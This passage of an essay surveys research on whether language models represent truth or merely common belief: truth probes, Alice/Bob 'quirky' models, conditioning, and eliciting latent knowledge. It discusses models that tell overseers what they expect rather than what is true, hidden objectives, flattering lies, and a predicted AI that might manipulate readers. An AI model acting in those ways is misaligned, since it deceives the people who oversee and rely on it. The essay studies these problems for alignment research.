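3. The model averages the results. After "France, Paris" they cancel out. After "France, Rome" the matrix has added Paris and Italy and subtracted France and Rome, so nothing cancels.
4. A standard step called *layer normalization* rescales the total to a fixed length. Anything left over from a false pair uses up some of that length, so everything else shrinks.

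For example, suppose the rest of the vector has length 3, and only false pairs have a leftover part, of length 4 and at right angles to the rest. The total length is then 3 for a true pair and 5 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the rest of the vector has length 1 for a true pair and 0.6 for a false one. A linear probe can detect this difference. The same shrinkage makes the model less confident about the next attribute, which lowers its loss on false examples.

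When the researchers trained every part of a one-layer model on examples that were 99% true, it learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorized the facts, and it predicted the memorized attribute with near certainty even after a false first pair. A probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false pair. This separation still emerged, more slowly, when only one training example in 1,000 was false, but not when every example was true.

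Larger transformers trained on short English sentences followed the same pattern. But each model learned only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction would work for several types.

### The same pattern in pretrained models

For statements about what language someone speaks, Llama 3 8B was about 4.6 times as likely to give the correct answer after two true sentences as after two false ones. After the false sentences, shifting the activations towards the average for true statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again, which suggests that the model uses the signal when it predicts text.

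Ravfogel and colleagues also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, a base model, from different points in its pretraining. They used the probe to detect whether the preceding statements were true or false. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
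|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorization and the truth signal grew together here, without the clear gap between phases seen in the small models. Layer normalization didn't seem to create the signal either. The researchers present their circuit as one way a truth direction could arise, and large models may well have others.

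### When the common answer is false

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is its most frequent one. The circuit compares each statement with what the model has memorized. If most text says that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the same circuit would mark a correct denial as false.

True statements tend to appear together, which could in principle correct this. Suppose 20% of writers reject the knuckle myth and are right about 95% of ordinary facts, while the other 80% repeat the myth and are right about 75%. A denial of the myth is then evidence that the writer's next statement will be correct. Learning this reduces a model's average prediction loss on that statement by about 0.035 bits, and it requires the model to treat the denial like other true statements, even though most writers disagree with it.

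This works only if the people who reject a popular falsehood are more reliable than average about other things. If most of them are conspiracy theorists who happen to be right about this one, the same reasoning would lead a model to group the truth with falsehoods. We can't tell from Ravfogel and colleagues' data whether models learn to do any of this, because none of the subjects in the data has a popular wrong answer.

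### What a truth probe might be measuring

Researchers found truth directions before anyone had a good account of how they arise. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover a model's latent knowledge even if imitating people has taught it to repeat their errors. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, needs no labeled answers. They give the model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then search for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It remained accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

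In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of statements linearly. They introduced a simple probe that uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency can't distinguish truth from other properties. A probe could meet Burns and colleagues' criterion perfectly by tracking any property that some questions have and others lack, such as containing the word "shed". It would give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all the others.

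This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, probes trained without labels were no better than chance at identifying positive reviews. Many of them detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. (They may only have detected whether her answer matched the proposed one, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

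Another test used a prompt in which Alice dislikes capitalism and so always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Probes on Chinchilla did poorly on TruthfulQA's misconceptions with a plain prompt, and better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret the questions literally.

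Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have similar problems. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that contrast-consistent search sometimes picked up features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency isn't enough.

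Labels solve the banana problem, and the probes Farquhar and colleagues trained with labels worked well. But the labels come from people, and if everyone agrees about the labelled statements, "true" and "widely believed" fit the labels equally well. If 1% of a test's statements are popular misconceptions, a perfect detector of common belief would still score 99%.

Plausibility causes a similar problem, since "Paris is in France" is a more likely sentence than "Paris is in Japan". *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) checks for this by training a probe on non-factual text with likely and unlikely next words, then applying it to factual statements. If this probe also separates true statements from false ones, plausibility may explain part of what truth probes detect.

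Studies also disagree about how general truth directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalize well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes carried over between most kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, but failed on lies meant to please the user. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models and found that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. It also found a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false. Even a probe that generalized perfectly across subjects could still be tracking common belief.

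### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

A cleaner test is to give a model a known reason to answer wrongly and see whether it still represents the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". For example, if asked whether 34 + 25 = 59, the model should answer "true" for Alice but "false" for Bob, who always adds one to the first digit of the true sum and so gets 69. The researchers used 12 sets of questions and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

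They trained linear probes only on Alice's examples, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. On Bob's examples, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output. To choose a layer without using Bob's examples, the researchers picked the earliest one whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's examples as the best one.

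With this choice, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between detecting Bob's answers and detecting Alice's. They also trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, which for sums meant larger numbers. The best type then recovered 75% of the gap and scored 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained directly on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. More capable models gave better results.

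Bob's errors also help to show when predicting a mistake requires the truth. For sums and products, the model needs the true result to work out Bob's. For other questions it doesn't:

| Question | How Bob decides | Does his rule need the right answer? | Gap recovered on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Adds one to the true sum's first digit | Yes | 81% |
| Is this product correct? | Adds one to the true product's first digit | Yes | 88% |
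| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Checks whether it is east of Greenwich | No | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Looks for positive words | No | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for words such as "not" in the second | No | 86% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Checks whether it appears in the passage | No | 40% |

The probes recovered the truth about as well on most of the questions where Bob's answer could be worked out without it, so the models weren't representing the truth only as a step towards Bob's errors. Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't simply follow the model's output on Alice's examples either. This suggests the models represented both characters' answers whichever name was in the prompt, as in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues. A probe would then find whichever set of answers it was trained on.

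The training made this easier, since every model had also learned to give Alice's correct answers to the same kinds of question. It may be simplest for a model to work out both answers and choose between them near the end. In most of the experiments, the researchers also limited the kind of change fine-tuning could make to the model. When they let it change all the parameters, the best type of probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76% (leaving out the largest model).

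A popular misconception is more like a training text written entirely by Bob. A model would still have to work out true sums to predict his sums, but his answers about cities would give it no reason to learn which hemisphere each city is in.

Mallen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might always use some process that doesn't track truth but happens to agree with it on every question people can check. Reporting common belief could be such a process, and the Bob experiments wouldn't reveal it, because their hard questions were not ones that most people get wrong.

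### Statements that most people get wrong

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closer to separating truth from belief. They had models play 15 characters, including Darwin and other historical figures. They compared false statements each character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Their probes used a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

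After fine-tuning on a character's answers, Llama 3.3 70B spoke convincingly in character, but the probe's average score for falsehoods the character believed was only 0.43, up 0.05 from before the fine-tuning. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The probe was therefore detecting something other than what the character would say.

These figures imply that the once-popular falsehoods already scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning. This might be because old books repeat them, or just because they sound scientific. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Modern writers have also said many times that there is no aether, so a probe that tracked today's majority view would have given much the same results.

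Other evidence suggests that probes do reflect the claims in a model's training text. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that all assumed the same falsehood, truth probes often rated the falsehood as true. The 2025 study *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* applied probes to models' own answers and suggests that probes detect what a model believes, which can differ from what is true. The probes' readings helped predict whether a model would take back a wrong answer. Such probes are useful for measuring honesty, but they would presumably rate a misconception as true if the model had absorbed it.

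Probes are unreliable even at detecting what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested them on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that contradicted what the models said. The probes did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

Most tests also leave out the cases that would separate truth from common belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question that the model's ordinary assistant persona gets wrong, because it studies whether probes can recover knowledge the model has already shown. The exclusion is reasonable for detecting lies, but the paper therefore never tests the probes on errors that the model shares with its sources.

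Research on popular myths has mostly tested models' answers. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) uses 50 myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. But psychologists had published corrections of all 50, so a model could have learned the right answers from their writing.

A test with myths also has to prevent a probe from succeeding by recognizing the tone of a correction. Namjoo and colleagues tried to fix this in benchmarks by having a language model write false answers that also contain negations and hedges. This is awkward because a plain denial of a myth is usually true. For example, "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" can't serve as the false answer, so the model has to include negations in an answer that still asserts the myth.

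No published study appears to show a probe being right where nearly all of a model's sources were wrong. Testing for this requires a claim that dominates the training text but that researchers know is false. If researchers know the truth, the training text of an ordinary model probably contains it too. A model such as talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, could avoid this problem. For example, most geologists in 1930 rejected the idea that continents move. Researchers could train a probe on statements that were uncontroversial then and still are, then see how it rates "The continents have moved". A probe that tracked common belief would rate it as false.

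## From knowing the truth to stating it

A base model that predicted text perfectly would be as likely as the writers of its training text to repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, even if it represented every truth, including those the writers missed. Pretraining penalizes a model for stating a truth where the writers would have repeated a myth.

So even if the rest of Sutskever's argument holds, it shows only that a model has *latent knowledge*, information that it represents but doesn't necessarily state. Truth probes are meant to read this knowledge from the model's activations. To get the model to state it, we can describe a better author in the prompt and let the model predict what that author would say, or we can train the model further on questions whose answers people can check.

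### Prompting for a better author

A base model predicts the text that follows a prompt, which researchers call *conditioning* on the prompt. If the prompt identifies the person answering as a rheumatologist, the model is less likely to repeat the knuckle myth, because rheumatologists rarely repeat it. This is referral to an expert again, and it works for any misconception that some recognizable group of writers has corrected. If every writer shares the misconception, the prompt has to describe an author better than any in the training text.

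Sutskever hoped that a capable enough model could extrapolate to such a person. This might work for some subjects. Suppose pupils get 60% of long multiplications right, accountants 80% and mathematicians 95%. A model that can multiply, and has learned that people with more training make fewer mistakes, could predict that someone with even more training would always be right.

On other subjects, the same extrapolation could lead away from the truth. In text from before 1931, schoolchildren might have no opinion about whether continents move, while most geologists are confident that they don't. A model that extended this trend to someone wiser than the geologists would predict even more confidence that continents don't move. To get this right, the model would need to have learned that wise people write what is true, not just what well-educated people agree on. Its training text would contain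 very few examples where the two differ.

According to a summary of his second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said current models generalize dramatically worse than people. His example was a model that alternates between introducing a bug in some code and fixing it. His 2023 argument was about a model that is "smart enough", so these remarks don't contradict it. But they suggest some caution about current models, because predicting a person who has never existed is a demanding kind of generalization.

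### What a prompt can and can't tell a model

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of conditioning. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The "cameras" are the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt can establish only that the cameras have recorded something, not that it is true. If you write "The following answer is correct", the model predicts what comes next in a document containing that sentence, and the answer in many such documents is wrong.

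For example, they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that, unfortunately, there is no single solution. This was a fair prediction of what a document with that title would say. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model announced a full solution and described it in general terms. Hubinger and colleagues point out that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it. (This model had also had further training, so the example says less about base models.)

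Dating the document in the future doesn't obviously help. A similar model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. It may have treated them as present-day fiction about the future. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its real date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a future date more convincingly.

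They also suggest adding more evidence to the prompt, such as signed statements from experts who endorse the document. Suppose that for every author who has found a truth everyone else missed, 1,000 cranks falsely claim to have found one. The odds that such a claim is true are then 1 to 1,000. Three independent endorsements would make the odds even if experts were ten times as likely to endorse a real discovery as a crank's claim. But this assumes that the experts can recognize the truth. On a question they all get wrong, they are more likely to endorse the wrong answer, so their endorsements make the prompt worse.

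A prompt can also describe work so advanced that no conceivable human society could produce it, and the model will then predict what an AI would write. Similarly, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was that exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 it was that a computer had. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the predicted AI might be hostile and write to manipulate its readers. But even a friendly AI would be a poor guide to the truth if the model knew such AIs mostly from science fiction.

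Hubinger and colleagues advise trying a series of prompts that ask for steadily better work and stopping when the results no longer improve. This makes sense for tasks where people can measure improvement. If everyone has the wrong answer to a question, though, nobody can tell which prompt produced a better one. They are still fairly hopeful about more modest uses. They think careful conditioning could reach slightly superhuman ability, for example by predicting the results of long research projects that people could have carried out but didn't.

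### Prompting for a record

Changing the kind of text may work better than changing the kind of author. Hubinger and colleagues note that a prompt can describe a researcher starting a project and then have the model write an observation from a year later, which requires it to infer what happened in between. For knuckle cracking, the prompt could be the methods section of a large study comparing people who crack their knuckles with people who don't, followed by the start of a sentence reporting how many in each group had arthritis. That number depends on the facts, so a model that represented the truth would use that truth to predict it. BrainBench tested something similar with real results.

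The prompt still has to specify records that aren't distorted. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a new remedy is useless. As in the earlier example, 5 in 100 trials of a useless remedy look favourable by chance, and journals publish all the favourable trials but only 10 in 95 of the others. Suppose also that 80% of trials of a remedy that works are favourable. The model should then give a published trial of the new remedy a 58% chance of being favourable, and a trial from a registry that reports every trial a 12.5% chance. Someone who prompted for a journal article and took the more likely result as the model's opinion would conclude that the remedy probably works.

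### Honest answers and expected answers

The further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant may just be another form of conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that many such models are still predictors, though they are unsure about those trained on human ratings. If an assistant is still a predictor, it predicts what a careful and helpful character would write, and its training has the same limits as prompting a base model with a description of that character. Alternatively, the training could produce a model that reports what it represents as true.

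Paul Christiano has described two policies a model could learn from such training. It could give the best answer it can from everything it has learned, or it could give the answer that the people checking it would give. Developers can only reward answers that people are able to judge, and on those questions both policies give the same answers. The policies differ on questions that people would get wrong, including those where all the writers missed the truth.

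*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the view from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions that lead to a video in which the diamond looks safe.

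However, the diamond would also look safe if someone stole it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video, the predictor has to represent the screen and the theft, so it has latent knowledge that the diamond is gone. To access this knowledge, the owners add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened.

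Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and says that.

| What the thief does | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Safe | Safe |
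| Takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| Puts up a screen slowly, then takes the diamond | A screen going up, then a diamond | Gone | Gone |
| Puts up a screen between two frames, then takes the diamond | The diamond | Gone | Safe |

The owners can correctly label scenes like those in the first three rows, but they would mislabel the one in the last row because the video is their only evidence.

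If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator. Suppose the people labelling 10,000 yes-or-no questions get 2% of them wrong in a way a model could predict. A direct translator that allows for a 2% error rate has a total loss of about 1,400 bits, while a perfect simulator of the labellers has zero. This matters for misconceptions because the people who rate a chat assistant's answers probably share many of the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text.

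### Why the simulator may be simpler

When both reporters fit the labels perfectly, training may favour the simpler one. At first, the direct translator seems simpler, because it needs to locate each human concept in the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions from what they see.

But the simulator's length depends only on the people it simulates, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator may get longer. Christiano and colleagues use the example of counting the people in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator can count those shaped like people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which collections of molecules make up an object. A predictor that represents atoms or fields would require further steps. If the simulator takes 50,000 bits, and the translator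 takes 10,000 bits plus 20,000 for each extra level, the translator becomes longer than the simulator at three extra levels.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to work with the laws of physics in this way, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to understand.

Pretraining gives another reason to expect the simulator in a language model. It has already taught the model what people would write, so the model has most of a human simulator before further training begins, and that training only has to make use of it. The sceptic's writer model would then matter after pretraining too, as a ready-made way to satisfy human raters.

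Developers could try penalizing computation instead of length. The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning about the video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, so this penalty might favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising than a penalty on length, but the human reasoning needed for the training questions might be easy enough to simulate with little computation.

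Another proposal was to penalize a reporter that waits until the predictor has worked out the final video, since the theft happens earlier. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera perfectly and then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides, so a reporter that predicts their belief doesn't need to wait for the final video.

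Christiano's group then offered prizes for better ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but it also describes how each of the main approaches could fail. One approach starts from pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. Only a translator's answers would differ between the two, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a simulator could earn this reward by using irrelevant details of the predictor's state to vary its answers at random.

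These failures don't show that training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure.

### A proof and its limits

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem mathematically. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Some code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say.

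They proved two results about this kind of training:

- If the engineer makes mistakes during training and a model can learn their pattern, then any model that earns the highest possible reward in every situation must predict the engineer's judgement and not the truth.
- If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code, a training method with no preference among equally capable models may still produce one that predicts the engineer.

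The paper's title is stronger than the second result, which shows that honesty isn't guaranteed but not how likely it is. Real training methods favor some equally capable models over others, for example simpler ones, so it still matters whether translation or simulation is simpler. The proof also assumes that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the translation problem that most worries Christiano and colleagues.

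The first result is more troubling for a model meant to correct its sources, because shared misconceptions produce labelling mistakes whose pattern a model can learn. Perfect feedback on easy questions avoids this, so developers should leave out questions the raters might get wrong, even though this also leaves out the questions on which the two policies differ.

### Whether honesty carries over to harder questions

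Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that understanding. Language models also learned their concepts from human text, so the translation may be simple. Linear probes can read places, dates and the positions of Othello discs from a network's activations, which suggests that at least some translations are simple.

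Experiments from 2023 on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one, gave mixed support. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), the strong model corrected some but not all of the weaker model's errors, and it reliably did better if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. Harris and colleagues suggest that models can correct errors when the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to the feedback, but tend to learn errors that follow a simple pattern. The shortest codes in the compression example likewise corrected scattered errors and reproduced shared ones.

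More recently, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit falsehoods. A model gives either a right or a wrong answer to a school-level question that it is able to answer, and is trained to respond honestly when someone then asks whether it was telling the truth. For example, it might have said that cell death due to injury or disease is called apoptosis, when the right answer is necrosis. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the training carried over to a quite different kind of question, and the models also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had given them.

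This is encouraging, because a model that only stated what an unsuspecting person would believe should have denied having a hidden objective. But a model's objective is a fact about the model, and the model could already answer the school questions. The result suggests that training can make a model more likely to state what it knows, but it doesn't show that the model would contradict its trainers' beliefs.

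*Split Personality Training* also describes work at OpenAI that trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. The reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions rarely left out misbehaviour. The paper's own method puts the honest character in an add-on to the network. The add-on is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answer.

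The experiment closest to Sutskever's imagined wise person is by Harris and colleagues, who tried to get a model to answer as if for a better judge than any it had seen in training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit sums and a user's answers, and the model had to say whether each answer was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how suggestible the judge was. In the test, the label described a judge who wasn't suggestible at all.

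The model then accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. However, only six of the nine training runs produced the improvement. The test also required less generalization than it might seem to. Telling the truth earned more than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1, so many of the judges in training already rewarded the truth. And the model could presumably add single digits before training.

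In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with four different slants, each labelled, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. Before this training, though, the model had scored 82.0%. The labels may therefore have helped it recover an ability that training on slanted articles had weakened, rather than go beyond its sources. An AI model scored the responses and a closely related model wrote the training articles, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results.

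The new mathematics that AI companies reported from their leading systems in 2026 suggests that a system that starts by learning from human text can end up stating truths that nobody had written down. But developers had also rewarded these systems for correct results, so their success can't be credited to predicting human text. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so developers can reward the truth directly and not just a rater's opinion of it. A comparable result from a base model that had never received such rewards would be stronger evidence for Sutskever's argument.
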